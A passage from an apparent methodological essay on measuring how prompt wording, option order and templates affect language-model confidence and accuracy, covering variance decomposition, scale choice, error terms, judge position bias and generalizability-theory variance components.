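Putting the correct option first now adds 19 percentage points on average, and T+ adds 6. The standard deviation within items is 13 points. The same steps give different shares of the variance within items:

| Effect | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Order | 58% | 54% |
| Item by order | 27% | 35% |
| Item by template by order | 7% | 4% |
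| Template | 6% | 5% |
| Template by order | 2% | 0% |
| Item by template | 0% | 2% |

The shares change because the S-shaped curve that converts log-odds to probabilities is steepest in the middle. Its slope is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5 but 0.09 at 0.9. Item 2 has the largest order effect in log-odds, and much of it falls on the steep part of the curve. That effect is 1.8 times item 1's in log-odds but 3.4 times in probability (41 points against 12), so the item-by-order share rises.

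The item-by-template interaction comes entirely from the curve that converts log-odds to probability. T+ adds an average of 0.4 to the log-odds of every item, but it raises the probability by 1 percentage point for item 1, 7 for item 2 and 10 for item 3. The increase for item 1 is small because two effects nearly cancel. T+ adds 1.2 to its log-odds when the correct option is first and subtracts 0.4 when it is last. The addition occurs near the top of the curve and raises the probability by only 8 points, while the much smaller subtraction lowers it by 6. *Marginal effects for the stochastic actor-oriented model* (2026), a paper about social networks, calls this kind of interaction "mechanical", as opposed to a "conceptual" one that is present before the conversion.

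Changing the scale can even reverse an interaction. Rohrer and Arslan, in *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, simulated a company's test of whether mentoring stops people from quitting. Mentoring cuts the probability of quitting from 4.5% to 1.1% among remote staff and from 46.0% to 32.1% among on-site staff. The effect is much larger for on-site staff in percentage points (13.9 against 3.4) but larger for remote staff in log-odds (1.46 against 0.59).

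Some interactions remain on any scale that keeps the readings in the same order. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, raised the problem of scale dependence for experiments that measure response probability. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, explain that a change of scale can remove an interaction unless the effects cross over. Item 1 has a crossover because T+ raises confidence under one option order and lowers it under the other, and no order-preserving scale can make both changes go in the same direction. Under T+, option order makes no difference for item 3 but a large one for item 2. This contrast also remains on every such scale, although its share of the variance depends on the scale.

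### Choosing a scale

Rohrer and Arslan argue that the right scale depends on the decision. If a hospital sends every answer with a confidence below 0.70 to a doctor, it needs to know how far a prompt moves the probability. A fall from 0.99 to 0.97 changes nothing for the hospital, even though it is larger in log-odds than a fall from 0.80 to 0.60, which would send the answer to a doctor.

Log-odds are better for studying how a prompt changes the model's calculation, at least for token probabilities. The model computes a score for each token and turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. Adding 0.5 to the score of the letter A adds 0.5 to its log-odds, whatever they were before. If there are only two options and the prompt favours A by a fixed amount, moving the correct answer from B to A raises its log-odds equally on every question. In probability,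 this preference would look like an item-by-order interaction. With four options, the effect varies somewhat even in log-odds, because it also depends on how the model divides the remaining probability among the wrong answers.

This argument doesn't extend to stated percentages, which the language model writes as text. Log-odds are also not the only unbounded scale. Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect*, studied people's tendency to believe statements they have seen before. In percentages, repetition usually had the largest effect on statements that people were unsure about. But when Aktepe and Heck compared four models on two datasets, the best was one in which repetition added a constant amount on the probit scale, which uses the normal distribution's curve instead of the logistic one. They also show that a constant shift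 on the probit scale is a larger shift in log-odds for very plausible and very implausible statements.

When there is no clear reason to prefer either scale, it is sensible to report results on both, as Rohrer and Arslan recommend. In the twelve-cell example, order accounts for the most variation on both scales, followed by the item-by-order interaction. The template affects all items equally only on the log-odds scale.

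Scoring answers as right or wrong changes the shares far more than the choice of scale does. Suppose the model samples one answer in each cell according to the probabilities above, and a researcher scores it 1 or 0. As Stanford AIMS Lab explains, this adds random variance equal to the average of *p*(1 − *p*). Here that average is 0.178, about ten times the within-item variance of the probabilities themselves (0.018). The expected share for order drops from 54% to about 5%, although the model's confidence is unchanged. Having the model always give its top answer removes this noise, but it also hides any change in confidence that doesn't change the top answer. Shares from studies of accuracy therefore can't be read as shares for confidence.

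### The cost of a full crossing

Crossing all 24 orders of four options with all 24 orders of four demonstrations, 10 templates and 4 sets of label words gives 24 × 24 × 10 × 4 = 23,040 cells per item, or 11.5 million readings for 500 items. The largest full crossings require many predictions even with far fewer levels. In *Mind the instructions*, Weber, Bruni and Hupkes (2023) tested 1,536 combinations of model and prompt features on 600 questions each, for a total of more than 900,000 predictions. They analysed accuracy and included interactions of up to three features.

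A full crossing has 23,040 cells for one item, which allow 23,039 independent comparisons. Of these, 58 belong to main effects and 1,108 to interactions between two features. The other 21,873, or 95%, belong to interactions of three or four features, which few researchers would try to interpret.

The easiest way to save money is to use fewer levels. Two levels of each feature would need only 16 cells per item. A fractional design goes further and runs a selected part of the crossing. Here is half of a design with three features at two levels each:

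| Template | Labels | Order |
|---|---|---|
| + | + | + |
| + | − | − |
| − | + | − |
| − | − | + |

Each level appears twice, and each pair of levels from different features appears once, so the main effects don't get mixed up with one another. But the order is "+" exactly when the template and the labels have the same sign, so comparing the two orders also compares prompts where the template and labels match with prompts where they don't. That second comparison is the template-by-label interaction. Statisticians call the two effects confounded, or aliased. A difference of 1.2 between the orders could come entirely from the order, or the order could contribute 0.8 and the interaction 0.4.

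The template effect is likewise confounded with the label-by-order interaction, and the label effect with the template-by-order interaction. The three-way interaction cannot be estimated because it has the same value in all four cells.

Adding a fourth feature, such as demonstration order, allows a better compromise. The experimenter runs 8 of the 16 cells, setting the sign of the fourth feature to the product of the other three signs. Each main effect is then confounded only with a three-way interaction. The two-way interactions are still confounded in pairs, such as template by option order with labels by demonstration order.

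These designs work well if the higher-order interactions are small, which isn't guaranteed. In the twelve-cell example, the three-way interaction accounts for a larger share of the variation in confidence than the template does.

With many items, another solution is to run a random half of them through the four cells in the table and the other half through the four missing ones. The template-by-label interaction adds to the order difference in the first group and subtracts from it in the second, so averaging the two groups cancels the interaction and recovers the shared effect of order. It can't recover the effect on an individual item, because each item still has only four readings. A fraction is therefore good for screening many features for large shared effects, but poor for measuring how much those effects vary between items.

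### Missing readings and types of sums of squares

A full crossing can still become unbalanced if some readings are missing, for example because a model didn't state its confidence in a usable form. Suppose the T−O− readings for items 2 and 3, the two lowest under T−, are missing from the example. The raw average for T− then rises from 0.8 to 1.4, above the 1.2 for T+, which reverses the order of the two templates in the full data.

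The effects are also no longer orthogonal. Most of the remaining T− readings have the correct option first, so template and order overlap, and some of the variation could be credited to either. There are three common ways to divide it:

- **Type I** adds the effects to the equation one at a time and credits each with the improvement it brings. The result depends on which effect goes in first.
- **Type II** credits each main effect with what it adds once the other main effects are in the equation, leaving out the interactions that involve it.
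- **Type III** credits each effect with what it adds once everything else is in, including the interactions.

The ten remaining readings, in log-odds, give the following shares of the variation within items. All calculations adjust for items first. Type III also adjusts for the template-by-order interaction, and the interactions with items stay in the residual.

| Method | Template | Order |
|---|---|---|
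| All twelve readings, any type | 6.4% | 57.8% |
| Type I, template first | 0.0% | 57.5% |
| Type I, order first | 5.5% | 52.0% |
| Type II | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| Type III | 1.4% | 35.9% |

The share for order drops to 36% under Type III because order now overlaps with its interaction with the template, and Type III leaves out the variation that either could explain. The Type II shares add up to 63%, although template and order together explain only 58%. Type II comes closest to the complete data here, partly because the template-by-order interaction was small. It would be a worse choice if that interaction were large.

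With complete data, all three types give the same sums of squares, but published shares can still differ. In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 24 combinations of four features, with accuracy as the outcome, and reported both Type II and Type III results. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, the feature they call prompt variation has a sum of squares of 1.848 in both analyses. Its eta-squared, or share of the total sum of squares, is about 0.1% in the Type II analysis and 0.009% in the Type III analysis. The Type III total is larger because it includes the intercept, which measures how far the average score is from zero and makes up 92% of that total. Dividing by the variation around the average, as in the Type II analysis, would make the two shares equal.

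## When a prompt effect is a consistent direction and when it is scatter

A variance share has no sign. In the twelve-cell example, order accounts for 58% of the variance within items because putting the correct option first raises its log-odds by 1.2 on average. The share would be the same if putting it first lowered them by 1.2.

This distinction matters when averaging over prompts. If a researcher tries a hundred templates but always puts the correct option last, the templates' individual effects mostly cancel, but the full effect of the order remains in the average. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* similarly warns that averaging over several model judges reduces the variance but leaves any bias that they share.

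### Four kinds of variation

"Bias" and "noise" each cover more than one kind of variation, so they are too vague to separate these cases. Four kinds are worth distinguishing.

A shared shift affects all items. In the example, moving the correct option from last place to first raises its log-odds by an average of 1.2. A general preference for the letter A could cause this.

An item-specific shift recurs whenever the experimenter asks that item in that way. For item 2, the same move adds 2.2 under both templates, 1.0 more than the average across items. This would help predict item 2's reading under a third template, but not the reading for a new item.

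A combination effect depends on particular levels occurring together. For item 1, the move adds 2.0 under T+ but only 0.4 under T−. The three-way term of 0.3 for item 1 under T+O+ applies only to that prompt. Items can also share a combination effect, such as the template-by-order interaction of 0.1.

Finally, identical runs can give different readings. With one reading per cell, this could be the source of the 0.3. The experimenter would have to run item 1 under T+O+ several more times to find out. The 0.3 is a combination effect if the reading is always 3.2, and variation between runs if the readings scatter around 2.9, the sum of the other effects.

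The four kinds differ in when they recur:

| | Same prompt again | Same item, new template | New item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared shift | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Item-specific shift | Yes | Yes | No |
| Combination effect | Yes | No | Only if items share it |
| Variation between runs | No | No | No |

Researchers who use language models as judges already make some of these distinctions, but their measures describe verdicts rather than confidence. A judge typically reads two responses and picks the better one, so the order of the responses can affect its verdict much as the order of the options affects an answer. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) describes two measures of this effect: position consistency, which is how often the judge picks the same response after the two swap positions, and preference fairness, which is how far its choices favour one position over the other. Any effect of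 order lowers position consistency, but only a shared shift produces a consistent preference for one position. *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024) lists a third measure, repetition stability. *JudgeSense* (2026) separates inconsistency under repetition, which it attributes to decoding, from inconsistency under rewording, which it attributes to the prompt.

### Why residuals average to zero

The residuals left after removing the main effects and interactions average zero whatever the model does, because of how they are calculated. In the example, the residuals for item 1 are 0.3, −0.3, −0.3 and 0.3, which sum to zero. The residuals for each of the other items and in each column also sum to zero, because the fitting procedure moves any difference from zero into one of the other terms. If the model had given log-odds 2 higher in every cell, the overall mean would be 3.0 instead of 1.0, but the residuals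 would be the same.

This is more misleading when the analyst fits fewer effects. A nested analysis might only subtract each item's own average, which leaves these deviations:

| | T+O+ | T+O− | T−O+ | T−O− |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 1.2 | −0.8 | 0.0 | −0.4 |
| Item 2 | 1.3 | −0.9 | 0.9 | −1.3 |
| Item 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 | −0.4 |

The deviations average +0.6 when the correct option is first and −0.6 when it is last. This shared shift accounts for more than half of their variance, although they look like scatter around the item's true value because each row sums to zero. Averages of residuals are informative only when the analyst groups them by something the fit left out, which here is the option order.

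*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) used this kind of split for correctness, dividing the variance into differences between items' averages and variation within items, and counted the second part as sensitivity to the prompt. The earlier figure of up to half of the variance comes from this split. The same calculation on the twelve log-odds assigns 48% of the variance to the prompt, but does not show that most of that share comes from one consistent difference between two orders.

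Some of the variation in Brittlebench also had a direction, which the split into two parts can't show. Brittlebench reports how far accuracy fell from the original prompts to the worst altered version, and the gap between the best and worst versions. For typos and other changes to words, both figures were 6.49 points for Claude Opus 4.5, which suggests that no altered version beat the original. For paraphrases with Llama 3.1 8B, the drop was 0.00 and the gap was 3.23, so the paraphrases seem to have helped more often than they hurt.

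### What can be random in a deterministic model

A language model with fixed weights is a mathematical function. If the computer evaluates it exactly, the same prompt always gives the same token probabilities, and a reading of 3.2 is the model's value for that prompt. There may then be no random noise, since the residual of 0.3 comes from the model's weights just as much as the shared shift of 1.2 does.

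*DEPART* (2026), an analysis of models' performance across languages, has one observation for each combination of model, benchmark and language. It leaves out the three-way interaction on the grounds that including it would only relabel noise. That is reasonable if the scores contain noise. With exact token probabilities, however, it would be wrong to call the residual noise, because it would consist entirely of interactions that the analyst hadn't included.

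In a deterministic model, "scatter" therefore means variation across a population of prompts that the experimenter chose. The same model can have a different scatter across two option orders than across all 24. An experimenter who runs every prompt in the population knows the amount of scatter exactly.

One could reply that people can treat variation as random even when it isn't. A computer's random number generator is also deterministic, but someone who doesn't know its starting value can't predict its output and does well to use probabilities. In the same way, a researcher who picks a template blindly from a list of a thousand doesn't know how it will affect the model's confidence. *Hidden Measurement Error* similarly treats items and prompt wordings as random because the people who built the benchmark could have drawn other items or worded the prompts differently.

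I think this reply is right about prediction, but it makes randomness depend on what the researcher knows. Someone who discovers that templates ending in a colon raise confidence can predict part of what previously counted as scatter. The reply also holds only if the tested prompts are a fair sample of the prompts the prediction covers.

Random changes to a prompt can still have a consistent effect on the answers. Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, added random typos, informal spellings and missing punctuation to 3,822 short texts written by a model. Four judges then decided whether each text supported a stereotype-related claim about one of two people or about neither. Verdicts changed from "neither" to one of the people up to 120 times as often as they changed the other way. If the typos had no consistent direction, the two kinds of change should have been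 about equally common, since the judges had called about half of the clean texts neutral and there was room to move both ways. The asymmetry was significant for three of the four judges. Sampling can't explain it for the three that the researchers ran themselves, because those always gave their most likely answer.

Models served over the internet can also vary between identical calls. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, lists possible reasons, including how servers batch requests and small rounding differences. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reports that two judges from different model families changed some verdicts between identical calls, even with the model version fixed and the temperature set to zero, which is meant to remove random sampling. *Hidden Measurement Error* cites earlier work in which such effects shifted results by up to nine percentage points. For these systems,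 part of the residual can be random variation between calls, and measuring it requires repeated calls.

### Checking the sign item by item

The simplest check for a shared direction is to compute the effect separately for each item. In the example, putting the correct option first adds 1.2, 2.2 and 0.2. All three effects are positive, but three signs chosen by coin toss would all agree a quarter of the time. Getting a *p* value below 0.05 from the signs alone takes at least six items, all with the same sign.

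Real data can be much clearer. *BayesJudge* (2026), which measured choices rather than confidence, had judges compare pairs of texts in both orders and counted what happened when the swap affected the verdict.

| Judge | Chose first place both times | Chose second place both times | Inconsistent in another way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 | 794 | 113 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27 | 273 | 29 |
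| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38 | 68 | 36 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 almost always favoured the second place. DeepSeek-V4-Flash is a mixed case. *BayesJudge* describes its dependence on position as negligible, but if the pairs were independent, a split as uneven as 68 to 38 would occur by chance only about once in 200 times. Both can be true because a sign test measures how consistent an effect's direction is and ignores its size, so it can detect an effect too weak to matter much.

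### Choosing the error term

A test that uses the sizes of the effects needs a standard of comparison. ANOVA divides the mean square of the effect by the mean square of an error term, and the ratio is called *F*. A mean square is a sum of squares divided by its degrees of freedom, the number of independent comparisons it contains. The order effect has a mean square of 4.32. There are three candidates for the error term, and they give different answers:

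| Error term | Mean square | *F* | Degrees of freedom | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item by order | 2.00/2 = 1.00 | 4.32 | 1 and 2 | 0.17 |
| Residual | 0.56/2 = 0.28 | 15.4 | 1 and 2 | 0.06 |
| Template by order | 0.12/1 = 0.12 | 36 | 1 and 1 | 0.11 |

For a claim about new items, the right error term is the item-by-order interaction. It measures how much the order effect varies from item to item, and the more the effect varies, the less reliably an average over three items predicts the effect for a fourth. The test is equivalent to checking whether the mean of the three effects (1.2, 2.2 and 0.2) differs from zero. Their mean is 1.2 and their standard deviation is 1.0.

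The residual doesn't include this variation between questions. Suppose that putting the correct option first adds 1 to the log-odds of half of all questions and subtracts 1 for the other half, whatever the template, so the effect has no shared direction. A researcher who draws 101 questions at random will never get an average effect of exactly zero, because 101 is odd. The residual will be close to zero, so even a small average will be large relative to it. The researcher will find a significant effect every time, with a sign that depends on which questions were drawn.

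*Can We Count on LLMs?* (Ball, Chen and Herley, 2024) describes an older version of this mistake, in which experimenters sample people but draw conclusions about words. The psychologist Herbert Clark called it the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. In the example, two experimenters each pick some nouns and verbs and test how well people handle them. One finds that people do better with the nouns, and the other finds the opposite. Each result can hold up with new participants and the same words, even if there is no difference between nouns and verbs in general.

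In a study of prompts, extra runs and extra templates correspond to the new participants. They make the residual smaller or the estimates for the three items more precise, but estimating the effect on other items requires testing more items. If the effects kept the same mean and standard deviation, six items would bring *p* down to about 0.03.

The residual can be the right error term for a claim about the three items alone. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) similarly distinguishes prediction noise, which comes from drawing a new prediction for the same question, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Someone who cares only about a specific set of questions needs to measure only the prediction noise. If the readings are exact token probabilities, there is no prediction noise, so the average effect over those twelve prompts is 1.2 and no test is needed.

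To generalize to new templates, the analyst needs to know how much the order effect varies between templates. It averages 1.4 under T+ and 1.0 under T−. These values are close, so *F* is 36, but two templates leave only one degree of freedom, so *p* is 0.11. To generalize to new items and new templates together, the analyst has to estimate the variance between items and the variance between templates, and allow for both.

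Error terms estimated from so few items are also unreliable. The template effect happens to be 0.4 for all three items, so the item-by-template mean square is zero and *F* is infinite. Three invented items are not evidence that the template has the same effect on every question.

### Testing on new items, new templates and repeated runs

A less technical check is to estimate the direction on some items and see whether it holds on others. In the example, the order effect averages 1.7 on items 1 and 2 but is only 0.2 on item 3, so it has the same sign but is much smaller. This check is especially useful if the researcher noticed the effect while looking through the data, since an effect that stands out in one set of items tends to be smaller in the next.

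Item-specific shifts need the opposite test, with the same items under new templates. Here is how far each item's order effect lies from the average under that template:

| | T+ | T− |
|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | +0.6 | −0.6 |
| Item 2 | +0.8 | +1.2 |
| Item 3 | −1.4 | −0.6 |

Order has a larger than average effect on item 2 and a smaller than average effect on item 3 under both templates, so those deviations recur, at least across these two. The deviation for item 1 changes sign between the templates, which makes it a combination effect.

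A change in wording can have a consistent effect without showing which feature of the wording caused it. Ball and colleagues had GPT-4 count how often "mango" appeared in a list, with 500 random lists for each condition. Putting the list before the question rather than after it raised accuracy by 8 to 31 points across all five list lengths. This is strong evidence that one prompt was better than the other for lists of this kind, but weak evidence that putting the list first helps in general, because there was only one wording of each type and the two also differed in other ways. Testing the general claim would have required several wordings of each type.

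Repeated runs measure the remaining variation only if they are identical. Yagubyan had two judges compare 29 pairs of responses 50 times each and found that an average of 13.6% of verdicts went against the majority for that question. However, the response order varied at random between trials. A judge that always picked the first response would choose each response about half the time, so its consistent preference would look like instability. The 13.6% may therefore include an effect of order as well as variation between runs. *Pinned and Still Unstable* avoids this by keeping the order fixed for ten runs, then reversing it for another ten.

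Leaving out repeated runs causes a different problem when the outcome comes from random sampling. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) points out that with one sample per prompt, the analysis attributes sampling variation to other factors and may overestimate the effect of the prompt. Romanou and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their own single-run design and treat their estimate of prompt variance as an upper limit. For example, a model that states 80% confidence under one template and 70% under another might have stated either number under either template.

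### Directions that cancel

A prompt change can shift confidence in a clear direction within every template and still have no main effect. In the imaginary Model 3, reversing the options lowered confidence by 20 points under one template and raised it by 20 under the other. If this happened on every question, a test of the main effect would not detect it, whichever error term the analyst used. The effect would still not be scatter, because anyone who knew the template could predict its sign for a new item.

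The average also depends on which templates the experimenter included. With three templates of the first type and one of the second, reversing the options would lower confidence by 10 points on average. An analyst who finds a substantial interaction should therefore report the order effect for each template instead of relying on the average.

Weber and colleagues found something like this for accuracy when they tested calibration, which adjusts a model's output to correct for its preference for certain answers. On average, calibration lowered accuracy for all but the smallest model. But it interacted significantly with eight other factors or combinations of factors, and the smallest model reached its highest accuracy with calibration when they paired it with particular instructions and demonstrations. The direction of an effect can also reverse with the question. In the counting experiment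 by Ball and colleagues, making "mango" more common in the list lowered accuracy by 17 to 29 points for lists of up to 20 words and raised it by 5 to 7 points for lists of 30 or 40.

Some measures of position bias have the same weakness as spread, because opposite effects on different items cancel out. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measures position bias in 21 judges as the difference between 50% and the share of comparisons won by the response in position A. The lowest value was 0.002, for Gemini 2.5 Pro. This rules out a strong overall preference for one position, but a judge that favoured the first position for half the pairs and the second for the rest would also score close to zero.

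*DEPART* deals with a similar problem by estimating, separately for each model, how performance changes with the number of tokens the model's tokenizer uses for a given language. The languages that a tokenizer handles badly vary by tokenizer family, so the effects point in different directions and a pooled estimate shrinks towards zero.

Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, tried to measure how much of the sensitivity to templates is specific to individual examples. He scored replies by their overlap with a reference answer. For each dataset, he divided the gap between the best and worst template averages by the average gap between the best and worst templates within a single example, and subtracted the result from 1. This "interaction fraction" is zero if the same templates are best and worst for every example. It averaged 54% over 11 datasets and four models, but only 15%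 for HellaSwag, where a few templates did badly on nearly every example.

The interaction fraction is calculated from gaps between the best and worst templates, not from variances. If we treat the four columns of the twelve-cell example as four templates, the gap between the best and worst averages is 1.6, and the gaps within items are 2.0, 2.6 and 0.6, averaging 1.73. The interaction fraction is then 1 − 1.6/1.73 = 8%, although interactions with the item make up 34% of the variance within items. Sadrieh's 54% still shows that the best template often depends on the example. The models always gave their most likely reply, so the differences came from the prompts, not from sampling.

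### Random demonstration orders

Sometimes a feature's effect has a consistent direction that the experimenter can't see because of how they recorded the feature. Suppose a prompt contains four film reviews as demonstrations, two positive and two negative, and the experimenter shuffles them into one of 24 possible orders for every question. Suppose also that the model leans towards the last review's label, so that its log-odds for "positive" go up by 0.5 when that review is positive and down by 0.5 when it is negative.

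Of the 24 orders, 12 end with a positive review and 12 with a negative one. When the analyst codes the last label as a feature, the two groups differ by 1.0, and this difference accounts for all the variation between orders. If the analyst instead treats the 24 orders as unrelated levels, their effects look like scatter, with an average of zero and a variance of 0.25.

Whether the direction shows up also depends on how the outcome is coded. If the outcome is confidence in the correct answer, ending with a positive review raises it on positive questions and lowers it on negative ones. With equal numbers of each, these effects cancel, and the last label again has no main effect. The direction reappears if the analyst codes whether the last label matches the correct answer, because a match adds 1.0 on every question.

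The last label is worth recording. Weber and colleagues cite earlier research in which the recency of labels strongly affected performance, and Sadrieh describes a correction that estimates such preferences by giving the model an input with no content, such as "N/A". In their first experiment, Weber and colleagues drew new demonstrations for each prediction, partly to keep any particular order from distorting the average result. But this turns any effect of the last label into unexplained variation. In their second experiment, they made one property of the demonstrations a feature by comparing sets whose demonstrations all had the same label with more varied sets. Using a single label reliably lowered the accuracy of the larger models.

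A coded property can predict a difference in confidence without causing it. Of the 12 orders that end with a positive review, 8 begin with a negative one. A model that leaned away from the first label would therefore show a difference between the two groups, and the analyst would have to code both labels to tell the explanations apart. The analyst could also try many other properties, such as the length of the last review or whether the labels alternate. Out of 20 irrelevant properties, about one will have a *p* value below 0.05 by chance. An analyst who finds a direction this way should test it on new questions with newly shuffled demonstrations before concluding that the apparent scatter had a consistent direction.

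## Treating prompts as a sample: variance components

The shares in the twelve-cell example describe only the two templates tested. To learn how strongly confidence depends on templates in general, a researcher has to treat the tested templates as a sample from a population and estimate the variance of template effects in that population, which is called a variance component.

### Fixed and random features

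A feature is fixed if the conclusions concern only the levels in the experiment, and random if those levels are a sample from a larger population. For a fixed feature, the analyst reports the effect of each level, such as +0.6 with the correct option first and −0.6 with it last. For a random feature such as the template, the variance of the effects matters more than the individual effects, because the next user will have a different template.

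Option orders form a finite set, so an experimenter who runs all 24 orders of four options knows the average over orders exactly, apart from any variation between runs. For a random sample of *n* orders, the usual sampling variance of the average is multiplied by 1 − *n*/24, which is 0.75 for 6 orders, 0.25 for 18 and zero for 24. Ten options have 3,628,800 orders, too many to run in full.

Templates have no such list, because someone can always write another. The population they come from is also unclear. Ten templates from published benchmark code are a sample of what researchers write, while ten paraphrases from a language model are a sample of what that model writes. A variance component for one population may be wrong for the other.

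Other features can be treated either as fixed or as a sample. A researcher who picks "true/false" and "yes/no" because most people use those labels can treat them as fixed. The order of four given demonstrations can also be treated as fixed, since there are only 24 possible orders, but the four demonstrations themselves are a sample from a pool of thousands.

Treating the orders as a sample changes the arithmetic as well as the interpretation. If the two order effects of +0.6 and −0.6 are the only ones of interest, their variance is the average squared effect, 0.36. If they are a sample from a larger population, the analyst divides the sum of squares by one instead of two and gets 0.72, before any correction for noise.

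### Estimating the components

The method comes from generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972 for educational and psychological tests. A student's essay mark depends on the student, the question and the examiner, and a school may want to know whether a second examiner would make the marks more reliable than a second question would. The analyst first estimates the variance components from a crossed experiment, then uses them to predict how precise other designs would be.

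For item *i*, wording *v* and run *r*, a simple version of the model is:

reading(*i*, *v*, *r*) = *μ* + item(*i*) + wording(*v*) + item-by-wording(*i*, *v*) + run(*i*, *v*, *r*)

This looks like the ANOVA equation, but each effect is a random draw from a distribution with mean zero and its own variance. The analyst estimates those variances. If the equation also includes fixed effects, such as a separate average for each option order, it is a mixed model.

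The variance of the estimated effects is, on average, larger than the variance component because the estimates contain error. Stanford AIMS Lab derives the correction for estimates of models' abilities, where the variance of the estimates is the true variance plus the average squared standard error. The same reasoning applies to templates. If the average log-odds under ten templates have a variance of 0.05, and the squared standard error of each average is 0.02, the variance component is about 0.03.

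If the squared standard error were 0.06, the subtraction would give −0.01. A variance can't be negative, so most programs would report zero. A reported zero means that the templates differed no more than noise alone would make them differ, but the template could still have an effect.

Most researchers estimate all the components together by restricted maximum likelihood, or REML. Ordinary maximum likelihood finds the variances that make the data most probable, but treats the estimated averages as if they were the true ones, which makes the variances too small. For example, if two templates have averages of 1.2 and 0.8, their mean is 1.0 and the average squared distance from it is 0.04. The population mean is probably not exactly 1.0, and the average squared distance from any other value would be larger. REML allows for this by dividing the sum of the squared distances by one instead of two,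 which gives 0.08. It makes the equivalent correction for every fixed effect in a larger model, and it can handle missing cells.

### Safety ratings and exam questions

Solomon Messing used this approach in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*. Neither of the two experiments described here measured confidence. In the first, three judge models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) rated 141 replies to prompts from a safety benchmark as safe or unsafe. Each judge rated each reply under five wordings of the instructions and three temperatures, with eight repeats, which took 50,760 calls. In the second, three models answered 200 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering dozens of academic and professional subjects. A program, not a judge model, marked the answers right or wrong. With the same numbers of wordings, temperatures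 and repeats, this experiment took 72,000 calls.

Messing treated items and wordings as random, and models and temperatures as fixed. Researchers usually choose a judge deliberately, and temperature is more like a dose than a sample from a population. The shares of the variance in a single rating or answer were:

| Component | Safety ratings | MMLU correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Item | 22.1% | 49.6% |
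| Item by model | 44.2% | 20.6% |
| Item by wording | 4.0% | 7.6% |
| Wording | in "Other" | 0.5% |
| Wording by model | in "Other" | 1.5% |
| Residual | 28.5% | 19.8% |
| Other | 1.2% | 0.5% |

"Model" means the judge in the first column and the model answering the questions in the second. The largest source of variance in the safety ratings is disagreement between judges about which replies are unsafe. Wording accounts for much less of it, whether its effect is shared by all the replies (at most 1.2%) or specific to some of them (4.0%).

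Messing describes sensitivity to the prompt on MMLU as negligible, based on the 0.5%. That figure covers only the shift shared by all questions and all three models. The item-by-wording component, where a rewording helps on some questions and hurts on others, is about 15 times as large.

One of the five wordings was the original benchmark prompt, and a language model wrote the other four. Messing regards the wording component as a lower bound, because machine-written paraphrases may resemble one another more than wordings by different researchers would.

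### Projecting the precision of a new design

The components can be used to predict the error in an average score. An average over *N* items, *V* wordings and *R* runs per combination has the variance

item/*N* + wording/*V* + item-by-wording/(*N* × *V*) + run/(*N* × *V* × *R*)

where each name stands for that component's variance. Each component is divided by the number of separate draws that go into the average. A thousand items contain a thousand draws of the item effect, but if they all use one template, they contain only one draw of the wording effect.

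Here is a projection for one model's accuracy on MMLU, using the variances that Messing reports. With only one model, the item-by-model component becomes part of the item component, which is then 0.062 + 0.009 + 0.030 = 0.101. (The first two numbers are differences between questions within and between subject categories.) The wording component likewise becomes 0.001 + 0.002 = 0.003. The item-by-wording component is 0.011. The residual is 0.028, and I treat all of it as variation between runs. For 200 items, one wording and one run, the variance of the average is

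0.101/200 + 0.003/1 + 0.011/200 + 0.028/200 = 0.0037

The standard error is the square root, 0.061 or 6.1 percentage points. The next three designs each use 1,000 calls:

| Items | Wordings | Runs | Standard error (points) | Wording's share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 1 | 6.1 | 81% |
| 200 | 1 | 5 | 6.0 | 84% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 5.6 | 96% |
| 200 | 5 | 1 | 3.4 | 52% |

Repeating each call five times reduces the error by almost nothing, and using five times as many questions reduces it only slightly. Using five wordings nearly halves it. Wording accounts for only 2% of the variance in a single answer, but 81% of the variance in the average from the first design, because the other components have mostly averaged out. A component's small share of the variance in a single answer is therefore not a good reason to use only one prompt.

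The usual standard error, calculated from the spread of scores across the 200 questions, would be 2.6 points in the first design, 57% below the projected 6.1. Messing compared the two kinds of standard error across 45 configurations of the MMLU experiment, and the usual one was also 57% smaller on average.

The projection is too pessimistic for some models, though. Intervals based on the usual standard error still contained the model's overall average 93% of the time, because wording had little effect on two of the three models. The wording-by-model component pools all three, so it overstates the error for those two and understates it for the third. In the safety experiment, where the target was the average over all judges, the usual intervals contained it only 80% of the time.

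Comparing two models under the same wording cancels any shift that the models share and the difficulty of the questions for models in general, but it doesn't cancel the wording-by-model component. With 200 questions, one wording and one run, the variance of the difference is 2 × (0.030/200 + 0.002 + 0.028/200) = 0.0046, so the standard error is about 7 points. A lead of 5 points under one wording would be weak evidence that the same model would lead under most wordings.

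Shares of the variance in a single reading are thus very different from shares of the variance in an average, and published figures can be either. Two versions of *Hidden Measurement Error* give different shares for the same 141 safety items. In one, the item-by-judge interaction accounts for 44% of the variance in single ratings. In the other, it accounts for 16.7% of the variance in the overall average, and differences between the judges' averages account for 43.8%.

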